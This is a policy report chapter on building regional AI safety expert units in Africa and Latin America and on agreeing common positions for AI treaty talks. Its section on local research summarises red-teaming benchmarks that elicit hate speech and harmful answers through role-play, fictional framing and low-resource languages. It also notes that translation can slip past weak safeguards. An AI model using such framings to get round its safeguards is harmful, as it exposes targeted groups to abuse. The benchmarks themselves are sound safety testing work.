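A government with one full-time official would probably do best to spend most of that person's time on the UN consultations leading up to September 2027, which are open to every member and whose text could affect any later treaty mandate. The official could follow the summit mainly through its draft declaration and send evidence to the Panel in writing. A country with a safety institute should give the institutes' network equal priority, since the institute's technical staff can do that work without taking a diplomat away from New York. A country under pressure to host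 large data centres may need to focus on talks with the states that supply the chips, because a general text in New York will not settle the terms of its contracts.

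## Building a regional body of experts

A diplomat who handles every economic and digital question for a small mission has no time to test AI models as well. Other people have to do that work and get the results to the delegation before the meeting.

A delegation needs technical and legal help. If a draft treaty requires testing of models above a certain threshold, the delegation has to know which models would cross it now and which would in three years. It also needs a treaty lawyer, who might notice that an exemption for national security would let a party keep inspectors out of most of its data centres.

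Evidence of AI harm within global-majority countries is scarcer, because few people collect it. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that at an African roundtable in February 2026, the policy researcher Chinasa Okolo said that searching AI incident databases for "Africa" had returned material on African Americans. A government without recorded cases will struggle to argue that an international reporting scheme should cover the AI failures its citizens experience. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives the example of a medical translation model that makes mistakes in a language nobody tested it in.

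The delegation also needs experts who stay throughout the negotiations. Suppose a treaty takes four years to negotiate and a unit of 15 people loses a quarter of its staff each year. About five of the original 15 would remain at the end (15 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 4.7). If a tenth left each year, about ten would remain (15 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 9.8). Those who stay know why a phrase entered the draft and what another delegation gave up for it. Newcomers can seldom learn this from the files.

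A regional expert ecosystem is the combination of researchers, institutes, funding, training and links to government that lets a region produce this advice for itself. It has six main parts.

| Part | What it supplies | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People who can evaluate a model or draft a treaty article | Organisers keep inviting the same few experts |
| Senior posts | Supervision, and a reason for good researchers to stay | Trained people leave |
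| A permanent institute | Long contracts, records and a legal identity | Work stops when a project ends |
| Compute and model access | The means to test systems directly | Experts rely on developers' own reports |
| Steady money | Budgets that outlast a negotiation | Staff spend their time on the next application |
| A route into ministries | Questions from officials who will use the answers | Reports go unread |

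### Latin America

As of mid-2026, Latin America has talented people and some training but no permanent AI safety institute. The region's largest AI safety group is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members around the University of Buenos Aires. The hub offers courses, weekly workshops where participants implement recent safety papers in code, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend.

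Its members have published research on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and on making tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks more robust. They have also looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence, a task very close to what a negotiating team would ask of them. Much of this work came out of hackathons, events where volunteers build something in a few days. The participants had no laboratory to return to, so they had little chance to develop the work into a longer programme.

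Two of the region's best-known programmes have closed: Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The oldest of these regional efforts began in 2022, so few people in them have enough experience for a senior post. Several Latin American universities have strong machine-learning groups, but as of mid-2026 none had a group dedicated to technical AI safety.

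Brazil has come closest to creating a public institute. Two policy organisations in Rio de Janeiro, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute that would advise the government without regulating companies. They designed it for a country that uses frontier models but doesn't build them. The proposed institute had no legal mandate or budget by mid-2026. Brazil's government separately announced an institute with an environmental focus at the Paris summit in 2025. The country's main AI bill, PL 2338, covers general-purpose models and the reporting of serious incidents but would not set up a safety institute.

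The American foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has been the main funder of AI safety training and organising in the region, giving an estimated $800,000 across a handful of grants. The national science councils support AI research but have no identifiable budget line for safety. Larger sums have gone to LatamGPT, a Chilean-led project to build an open model trained on regional text. By mid-2026, its developers appeared to have published no systematic safety evaluation.

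### Africa

Africa now has more institutions working on AI safety, though most are young and depend on foreign money. The ILINA Program in Kenya trains early-career researchers in both governance and technical work. Its *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects that turn evaluation results into recommendations for African governments. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* records an appeal to fund stipends of $12,000, comparable to those of similar fellowships elsewhere. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal. The money goes through a fiscal sponsor, an outside organisation that receives grants on ILINA's behalf.

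The largest cluster is in Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa, a local group, ran a fellowship there with the University of Cape Town and foreign partners, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Foreign foundations paid for it, and Lambda, an American cloud company, supplied computing time. Another programme, lasting three months, began there in November 2026.

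The university also leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with money from the Canadian and British governments. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the hub as the twelfth laboratory in a network at African public universities and the first to specialise in policy and governance. According to the hub's *About the Hub*, it plans places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, as well as a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers. This mix is sensible for training junior staff, but one doctoral place will not produce many future directors.

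The hub's other leader, the Global Center on AI Governance, has one of the better routes into ministries. It acts as secretariat for a network of policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) counts 13 staff, who together gained 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts during the year.

Kenya has belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes since 2024. But Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) found no dedicated safety institute in Africa in September 2025, so Kenya seems to have been a member without one. The article also cites a finding that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

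### The task force that Africa has not yet built

The most detailed plan for a regional body came from Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They addressed it to the Africa AI Council, a new advisory body under Smart Africa, an alliance of some 40 African governments. The plan has two steps:

1. The council would immediately convene a temporary working group of existing African experts. They would draft a common regional stance, advise the council and represent it at international meetings.
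2. The working group would lead to a permanent task force on AI safety and security. Its staff would check models in use against African standards, study how risks appear in particular countries and help governments set up their own units.

As national units matured, the task force would become a place for them to share results. Wiaterek and her co-authors preferred to start regionally because plans for national AI governance often take one to two years or more, and few African states could staff a unit alone. They also cited Africa's exclusion from the institutes' network. That overstated the problem, because Kenya was already a member, but more than fifty other African countries still have no direct source of information.

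Smart Africa formally established the council in November 2025, six months after the proposal. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists its 15 members, seven of them ministers. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange, and Vukosi Marivate of the UN's scientific panel. The council works on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not a separate theme, but a safety working group could fit under governance, which iAfrica's *Smart Africa Launches Africa AI Council to Drive Continental AI Strategy* defines as covering regulation, standards and ethics.

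The council's March 2026 strategy focused on growth. It proposed an AI fund and estimated that the continent would need 900 megawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé*. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the council had convened the working group or the task force.

Smaller bodies have appeared in the meantime. On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and a private partner, AICE Africa, opened an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. The centre will train auditors and regulators from the region, but its testing laboratory is still only a proposal, according to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that the Africa Public Interest AI Council, a six-member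 advisory group, launched the same month with support from Open Society Foundations for an initial two years. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues, proposes an annual safety forum at African Union level, which could at least bring these bodies together.

Southeast Asian governments have done more to work together on safety. When Malaysia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, it promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network to connect member states' work. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began in New Delhi in February 2026, links organisations outside government. Its fifteen members include the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and an institute at IIT Madras in India. The network could spread testing methods quickly between continents, but governments don't have to take its advice.

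### What local researchers can find

Developers mostly train and test their models' refusals in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies, concluded that this training carries over poorly to languages with little data. It also found that existing benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, rely heavily on translation and often miss culture-specific harms.

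The best recent safety measurements for Africa are in *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak each language, and three local native speakers checked whether the scenarios were realistic. Each scenario produced two harmful requests and two harmless ones, so a tested model could not score well by refusing everything. A second AI model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for safety.

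| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

A delegate who told a meeting in late 2026 that leading models are unsafe in African languages would therefore be partly out of date. The best closed model has nearly eliminated the gap, but it remains very large in small open-weight models, which are cheap to run and attractive to a clinic or ministry with little money. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the top-scoring model and may favour its style, although Azime and colleagues also had people check a sample.

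Native speakers can also tell whether a model refused a request or failed to understand it. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language scored each answer separately for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Refusal rates reached up to 69 per cent in English and fell as low as zero in Yoruba, but the models often gave no harmful answer in Yoruba because they had not understood the request. Counting only harmful answers would have made those models look safe, and the danger would have appeared once a later version learned better Yoruba. The models tested, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old by the time the results came out, so the method is now more useful than the figures.

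Local expertise is just as useful for rejecting weak evidence. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 per cent in four West African languages. However, the test used only 14 requests per language, and the scoring software looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also direct, while the others were framed as folklore or historical fiction. Gemini may still refuse less often in these languages, but a delegation that relied on these figures could easily be embarrassed.

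The leading example in Latin America is MiJaBench, from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents its 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, each designed to trick a model into producing hate speech against one of 16 groups. Each prompt combines a hateful statement, a setting such as a history lesson or a science-fiction story, and one of four methods of attack, such as asking the model to play a character. Because the methods and settings were the same for every group, differences in how often models refused mostly reflect which group the prompt attacks. Three AI models judged the 615,454 responses by majority vote, which matched human judgement about 90 per cent of the time.

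In MiJaBench's tests of 14 models, the share of attacks that a single model resisted varied by up to 42 per cent depending on the group targeted. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model resisted 31 per cent of attacks on Black people but only 7 per cent of those on people with mental disabilities. A smaller Qwen model treated the groups more equally, mainly because it resisted almost no attacks. The ranking of groups was similar in Portuguese but the differences were smaller, so MiJaBench is stronger evidence that models protect groups unequally than that they are less safe in Portuguese.

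The Brazilian researchers used hate speech written for each language because its meaning often disappears in translation. A slur involving watermelon that is offensive in American English, for example, means nothing in Portuguese. To test a remedy, they also retrained a small model on examples that left out Native Americans, and its resistance to attacks on that group still rose from 32 to 73 per cent. They did not check whether the retrained model also refused harmless requests more often, which would make it less useful.

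These findings matter outside the regions too, because anyone with translation software can put a dangerous request into a language where a model's safeguards are weak. They could support a treaty clause requiring developers to test each model in every language they offer it in. But none of these benchmarks measures whether a model could design a pathogen or evade human control, and local knowledge helps less in testing for those abilities.

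### Where to put it and who should pay

A national institute serves one government, which can give it legal powers and send its staff to negotiations. A regional unit can share scarce experts among many countries, but none of them may feel responsible for it. For most African and Caribbean states, the shortage of staff makes a regional unit the better choice, ideally with a named contact in each ministry. Brazil and a few others are large enough to support their own institutes and could offer places to neighbours. A regional body can also join international work directly, as the European Union does in the institutes' network.

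A university can host a unit quickly because it already has a payroll, students and computing staff. Wiaterek and colleagues suggested building on existing organisations, including ILINA and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg. However, universities promote people for publications, which doesn't reward the short, confidential advice that ministries need within days. A good compromise would be to host the unit at a university but give it a separate budget, permanent contracts and a written right to do unpublished work for governments.

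Foreign funding creates a less obvious problem. Britain and Canada fund the Cape Town hub and would take part in negotiations on an AI treaty. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google and Meta, whose products the treaty would regulate. There is no evidence that any of them has interfered with the research, but opponents could cite these ties to discredit results they dislike.

Local public money can pay for serious testing, as Brazil's science ministry showed with MiJaBench. But a government might suppress findings about its own surveillance or election propaganda. The safest course is probably to combine local public money with other funding and cap each funder at about a third of the budget.

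Sending researchers abroad gives them skills and contacts that they can't yet get at home. In its appeal, ILINA lists placing Africans in leading AI governance organisations among its achievements. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, the advertisement for the current Cape Town programme, mentions former fellows' jobs at Anthropic, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. Emigrants can still review work or introduce colleagues to a laboratory, but it is harder for them to join a delegation in person, and their employers may forbid them to advise it. A region with little money should therefore create senior posts before it pays for many placements abroad, and then use secondments of six to twelve months with a guaranteed job at the end.

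### A budget for 15 people

A unit of 15 people could cover the main needs of a regional negotiating team for about $1.5 million a year. The estimate bases pay on the $3,000 monthly stipend in *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, or $36,000 a year, and assumes that senior staff earn twice that and the director three times. For hardware, it uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, which can run most open-weight models. The other prices are assumptions, and a real unit would need local quotes.

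| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 × $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Two senior evaluators, two treaty lawyers, one government liaison | 5 × $72,000 | $360,000 |
| Researchers | 7 × $36,000 | $252,000 |
| Administrators | 2 × $36,000 | $72,000 |
| Payroll tax, health insurance, pensions | 20% of pay | $158,400 |
| Chips | $500,000 spread over four years | $125,000 |
| Electricity | 24 kW all year at $0.15 per kWh | $31,500 |
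| Fees for using closed models | Assumed | $50,000 |
| Native-speaker reviewers in ten languages | 30 people × 60 days × $40 | $72,000 |
| Travel to negotiations | 15 trips × $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Premises, audit and other overheads | 15% of the items above | $193,300 |
| **Total** | | **$1,482,200** |

Pay makes up 53 per cent of the total. For comparison, stipends make up 46 per cent of the roughly $20,500 cost of each Cape Town fellow, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Chips, electricity and model fees make up only 14 per cent of the total. A unit that evaluates models needs far less compute than a company that trains them, so lacking a large data centre is a poor reason for a region to delay.

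The regional body might not have to buy the chips. In February 2026 an Italian-backed programme offered 1.5 million hours of chip time to 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Running 16 chips all year takes about 140,000 hours, less than a tenth of that offer. The programme was for work on climate, food and voice technology, but a similar one could include safety testing. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative also plans to share chips with researchers at other universities.

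Funding alone will not give a small unit every kind of access to closed models. Anyone with an account can test how such a model answers harmful requests, but testing it before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the company's agreement, and a small unit has little to offer in return. Governments could help by making such access a condition of public contracts, or by sending staff to joint tests with institutes that already have it.

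The assumption about pay is the weakest, because the best evaluators could earn much more abroad. Doubling the salaries of the director and senior staff would raise the total to about $2.1 million. That might still be good value if it kept them through a whole negotiation.

Typical grants are too small to fund the unit. A recent Canadian call on AI's effects in Africa offered 1 million Canadian dollars over 36 months, according to the University of Cape Town's *IDRC Call for Concept Notes*. That is $240,000 a year at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, and the unit would need six such grants at once. The $800,000 that Latin America received from its main foreign funder would cover the unit for between six and seven months. But if the 42 countries on Smart Africa's board divided the cost equally, each would pay about $35,000 a year, roughly the salary of one junior researcher. The African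 fund in the council's strategy sets aside $100 million for technical assistance, and the unit would use about 1.5 per cent of that each year.

### How such bodies fail

A unit can lose most of its experts while its published results still look good. If a programme trains ten people a year and eight take jobs in London or San Francisco, its annual report can list eight impressive careers even though the local ministry still has no one to consult. Funders can make this worse if they judge a programme by where its graduates go without asking how many remain available to advise a government.

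Other bodies close when their grants end. Latin American organisers had to cancel activities after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, because its founders had been major donors to the field. A planned ending can do similar damage, since a 36-month grant that starts when governments open negotiations could run out before they adopt a text. The final months are when a delegation most needs people who remember the earlier bargains. Funders could reduce this risk by renewing a year before the money runs out, or by paying part of each grant into a reserve.

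Some experts stay and have money but give advice that no ministry asked for. The Brazilian institute has careful designers but no official client. The African task force had a detailed plan for a council that did not yet have any members. According to Digital Watch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, complained at the February roundtable that many governments think AI means ChatGPT. Officials who know so little about AI are unlikely to commission an evaluation, so a new unit may have to teach them what to ask.

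The unit could begin with a written agreement to answer a ministry's questions by a fixed date. One of its staff could work inside the ministry for part of each week. African diplomats are also a possible audience. The African Union Commission convened the continent's ambassadors in Geneva on 7 September 2026 to coordinate their position on digital technology and AI, according to iAfrica's *Africa's AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*. If no government has sent the unit a request by the end of its first year, the unit should find out why before it hires anyone else.

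## Agreeing a regional position

Expert advice to a ministry can improve one delegation's work, but it has more influence when a group of states turns it into a common position, which they agree in advance and defend together in negotiations. Governments in the global majority would first have to settle some serious disagreements. Many of these governments set out their views at the UN in September 2026.

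### What six governments said

Pakistan accepts the case for limiting the pace of AI development but distrusts whoever would set the limits. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must be able to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He warned that a safety agenda could exclude countries from the technology if a few states set the pace and restricted everyone else. He said decisions could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". His objection would be much weaker if Pakistan had a vote on the limits.

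Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix present this line as a rejection of putting risk first, but the full speech, published by allAfrica as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is milder. Shettima compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He also asked for closer cooperation against cyberattacks, because they exploit the gaps between national responses. A Nigerian delegate could therefore support sharing incident reports without contradicting the speech, but would find a cap on training harder to defend at home.

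President Javier Milei of Argentina left less room for compromise. He promised not to regulate AI preventively and to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents. Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026) reports that he also wanted the West to lead in the technology, said he fully shared President Trump's view on this, and offered the United States critical minerals, energy and skilled people. A bloc that needed Argentina's consent could probably agree on training and investment but not on limits on AI.

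India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including its own models, according to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*. A year earlier, George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, had told the Security Council on India's behalf that AI governance and standards should address risks and build trust. The two positions are compatible if common standards let Indian developers build large models, which a strict ceiling would not. India also has some claim to speak for other countries, because Jaishankar chaired a meeting of like-minded developing countries in New York the same week as his remarks (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026).

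South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both want to help write the rules, and both link this to their minerals. South Africa is more worried about advanced AI itself. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, told Molobela that technology companies had themselves called for a slowdown because of uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour" (*SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, 2026). Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, then told the General Assembly that Africa must help define the rules and that the continent has the world's largest reserves of critical minerals (ABC Color, *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos*, 2026).

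The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa, focused on who profits. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* reports that she rejected an arrangement in which her country only mines raw minerals while the processing, research and most of the earnings stay elsewhere. She backed the UN Dialogue and a proposed capacity-building fund, but reports of her speech mention no position on limits.

The Group of 77 and China is an obvious place to reconcile these views. It agreed on what to demand for the UN's scientific panel, but agreeing on limits to frontier training would be much harder. Its joint statements need China's support, and China is one of the two countries that these limits would mainly restrain. A regional group with no frontier developer among its members could agree on such limits more easily.

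### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The two civil society networks that denounced the emerging AI order in July have proposed a principle for dividing the duties. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) includes "common but differentiated responsibilities" among five demands to the UN Dialogue. The phrase comes from climate diplomacy, where it means that all states share a problem, but those that did more to cause it and have more money must do more to solve it.

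The networks apply the principle mainly to support for developing countries. According to Lean, they want global commitments to help these countries build AI infrastructure and models under local leadership. A treaty could also apply the principle to limits, so that the states with the most compute accept the strictest limits.

Much would then depend on how the treaty sorted states into groups. The climate convention listed the richer countries by name. China was not on the list, so it had no emission target under the Kyoto Protocol. A similar list for AI would give China, one of the two leading AI powers, lighter duties, and the United States would almost certainly refuse it. The Montreal Protocol offers a better method. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. An AI treaty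 could likewise base a state's duties on the compute within its borders, so that its duties increased as it built more data centres.

### Which risks the treaty should cover

The same networks are most concerned about harms that are already happening. The moratorium they want would also cover spyware and social scoring, and they object to AI's use of land, energy, water and poorly paid labour. Many who share these concerns also believe that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

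Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about public opinion in two rich countries but weaker evidence about negotiations, where time is fixed. A delegate who spends a morning on tests for biological weapons cannot spend it on water use, so crowding out is more plausible in negotiations than among newspaper readers.

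Others argue that poorer countries are heavily exposed to both kinds of risk, so their governments are wrong to treat catastrophic risk as a rich country's concern. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize raised both together at the UN, warning that badly governed AI could deepen inequality, displace workers and expose critical systems, The Straits Times reports. A disaster that starts abroad can also do more damage in countries with less protection. Only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, when most people in rich countries had. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the same countries might again wait longest for vaccines.

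A further argument holds that the two kinds of risk are stages of the same process. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden disaster:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI does more of this work, they need people less.
3. Their reasons to serve people therefore weaken, and people have less power to correct them.

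A country that imports its AI could have even less control during this process, because the supplier would answer to another government. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, described an early form of the problem. He told the General Assembly that a few private actors already have great influence over how billions of people communicate, work and receive information, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*.

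Milei's speech contains a reply, although he was addressing a different fear. He pointed out that the world had about 800 million people when the industrial revolution began, and that if the number of jobs had stayed the same, more than 90 per cent of today's workforce would be unemployed. Instead, new jobs appeared. If that pattern depended on machines needing people to run them, AI that needs no operators could break it. A treaty provision against gradual loss of influence would also be hard to write, because no single event would show a breach. Parties could at least report regularly on which essential services would stop if a foreign AI supplier withdrew.

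A bloc can settle much of this dispute by asking which risks a state cannot manage alone. No Ghanaian law can stop a dangerous training run in California, so frontier limits belong in a treaty, as do a foreign developer's duty to report failures and its liability for damage. A government can stop its own police from using facial recognition without a treaty. Civil society groups still have good reason to want an international ban, since governments are often the ones misusing these systems, but many governments will try to keep it out of their common position for the same reason.

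### The nuclear bargain

Suspicion of "safety" in UN talks owes something to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. It contains a three-part bargain:

- States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material.
- The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but every party promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
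- All parties kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology promised to help others use it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has much in its favour as a model for AI. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of the weapons explain part of this, but nearly every state also joined the treaty, and inspections gave neighbours a way to check on each other.

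The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a warning because its promises turned out to be so unequal. Inspectors can check whether Brazil has diverted uranium, but the treaty sets no date for disarmament and gives nobody the power to inspect progress towards it. None of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises has given up its weapons, although together they have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s.

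Their critics also lost some bargaining power in 1995. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent, mainly in return for political commitments on disarmament and on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

Access also proved less secure than the treaty suggested. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming a group to control sales, and developing countries have complained ever since that these controls restrict their right to peaceful technology. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from their main rule, giving a state outside the treaty much of the trade that others had given up weapons to obtain.

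Renata Dwan, who worked on the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that this history affected the talks. Some developing countries asked whether "safety" was a way to block their access to AI, and suspected they were facing another non-proliferation treaty. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety, but describes it as very new. Pakistan still uses the language of the nuclear treaty, which it and India never joined. Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told a Security Council open debate that security measures must not block access to technology and that all states keep a right to its peaceful use, according to *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

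A technical weakness of the comparison is that civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI than for uranium. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent of the fissile form of uranium, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure how close fuel is to weapons grade. But the same AI model can help a hospital find faults in its network and help a criminal exploit them. Suppliers will therefore have more reason to restrict AI than reactor fuel. They could reduce the danger by giving other countries remote access to a model instead of a copy, but they could then cut off that access.

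A bloc that wants a similar bargain should insist that it has an expiry date and that inspections and deadlines apply to the leading states' promises as well as its own. It should also seek a vote in whichever body decides who gets access.

### What states can ask for

Most governments want some combination of five things.

| Demand | A clause that would deliver it | What the leading states would give up |
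|---|---|---|
| Access | Use of advanced models and shared compute at a set price | Some control over customers, and chips that they could use themselves |
| Evaluation capacity | Places for foreign evaluators in joint tests before release | Some secrecy about models |
| Finance | Fixed contributions to a fund | Money each year |
| Seats | Regional places on the body that sets limits | Freedom to change the rules alone |
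| Incident information | Reports of serious failures to all parties within days | Companies' control over bad news |

The finance clause needs to state an amount. At the first UN Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. According to Dawn's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future*, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said it was "crystal clear" that the fund would be created but gave no amounts. A bloc that accepts a fund without a sum or a list of contributors may get one with little money to distribute.

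The demand for a seat in international decisions on AI has wide support. The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* reports that Kenya wants developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers". Angola's president has asked for an African voice in strategic decisions on AI. But a seat has limited value to a state that can't evaluate models, because it would have to rely on what larger states say a model can do. For a region with few experts, the best early demand may be access to information about AI incidents. Providing it costs the other side little money, and it helps officials at home even if the rest of the treaty fails.

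### What states can offer or withhold

A region gains influence by withholding ratification only if a treaty's founders need its support. Suppose 60 states outside a region of 20 are willing to ratify a treaty. If the treaty takes effect after 40 ratifications, its founders can ignore the region. If it requires 70, they need at least ten of the region's states. Even then, refusing to ratify would put no pressure on a government that does not want the treaty, as the United States probably would not. Withholding ratification works better on governments that want broad support, such as the sponsors of the Call for Control.

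Votes are most states' strongest source of influence inside the UN. Africa's 54 members and the Caribbean Community's 14 have 68 votes together. If all 193 members voted under a two-thirds rule, 65 votes would be enough to defeat a proposal. But the United States and China can avoid the vote by dealing with each other directly.

A region can also set conditions for selling AI in its markets. American companies have many foreign users to lose. According to an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, cited in Lean, American models received about 93 per cent of worldwide visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025. India and Brazil could each make demands of these companies on its own. Africa produces less than 3 per cent of world output, so its countries would usually have to act together. A complete ban would hurt local users and be easy to evade, since anyone can download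 an open-weight model. Shared conditions for government contracts are more practical, because ministries control their own spending and suppliers can't evade the conditions.

Minerals offer less leverage than the September speeches suggest. The DR Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and can move the market. When it suspended exports in February 2025 and later introduced quotas, the price more than doubled within the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, and AI chips contain very little, so a cut-off would hurt carmakers and aircraft manufacturers long before it slowed AI training. Chinese companies also own many of the largest Congolese mines and refine most of the metal, so China could protect its own supply better than most buyers.

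Data centres need a lot of copper, and Chile, DR Congo and Peru together mine nearly half of it. To restrict supply, they would have to coordinate across two continents, lose income and accept that most of the damage would fall on builders and power companies. Minerals are therefore better suited to bargaining over factories and processing, which Suminwa asked for, than over limits on AI.

Data-centre sites give strong bargaining power to the few states with enough electricity, land and political stability. Hasan told the General Assembly that developing countries could not simply be a destination for data centres while others made the decisions. Before approving a site, a host can require inspections, a share of the compute for local researchers or copies of incident reports, but the company can choose a neighbouring country instead. If five countries in a region could host the same site,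 and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to common terms, the chance that all five do so is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The penalties President Trump has announced for building abroad would weaken hosts' bargaining power further, because fewer American companies would be looking for foreign sites.

Some governments have already given up some of this leverage. Argentina's 2024 investment law guarantees large investors 30 years of stable tax, customs and currency rules. A proposed extension, known as Súper RIGI, is now part of the country's debate on AI, according to Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026). Such long guarantees will make it harder for a government to add new charges when a treaty calls for them.

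States can also offer help that the leading powers would struggle to get otherwise. A country that hosts data centres can admit inspectors to them, and a regional unit can test models in languages that developers neglect. These offers are often more credible than threats because carrying them out doesn't harm the region.

### From expert paper to mandate

A bloc can turn these materials into a position in five steps.

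1. Experts write a short paper on the draft treaty, or on the likely one. It should say which members each article would affect, now and in several years, and what would happen if the talks failed.
2. Ministers approve a written mandate. It states the aims, who may negotiate and how members will decide on changes.
3. They agree on red lines, the terms without which the bloc will not accept the treaty. There should be few of these, because a bloc that gives way on one will have trouble defending the others.
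4. They list tradeable points, with an opening demand and a minimum for each.
5. They appoint a spokesperson, with a deputy, who may trade within those limits without asking every capital again.

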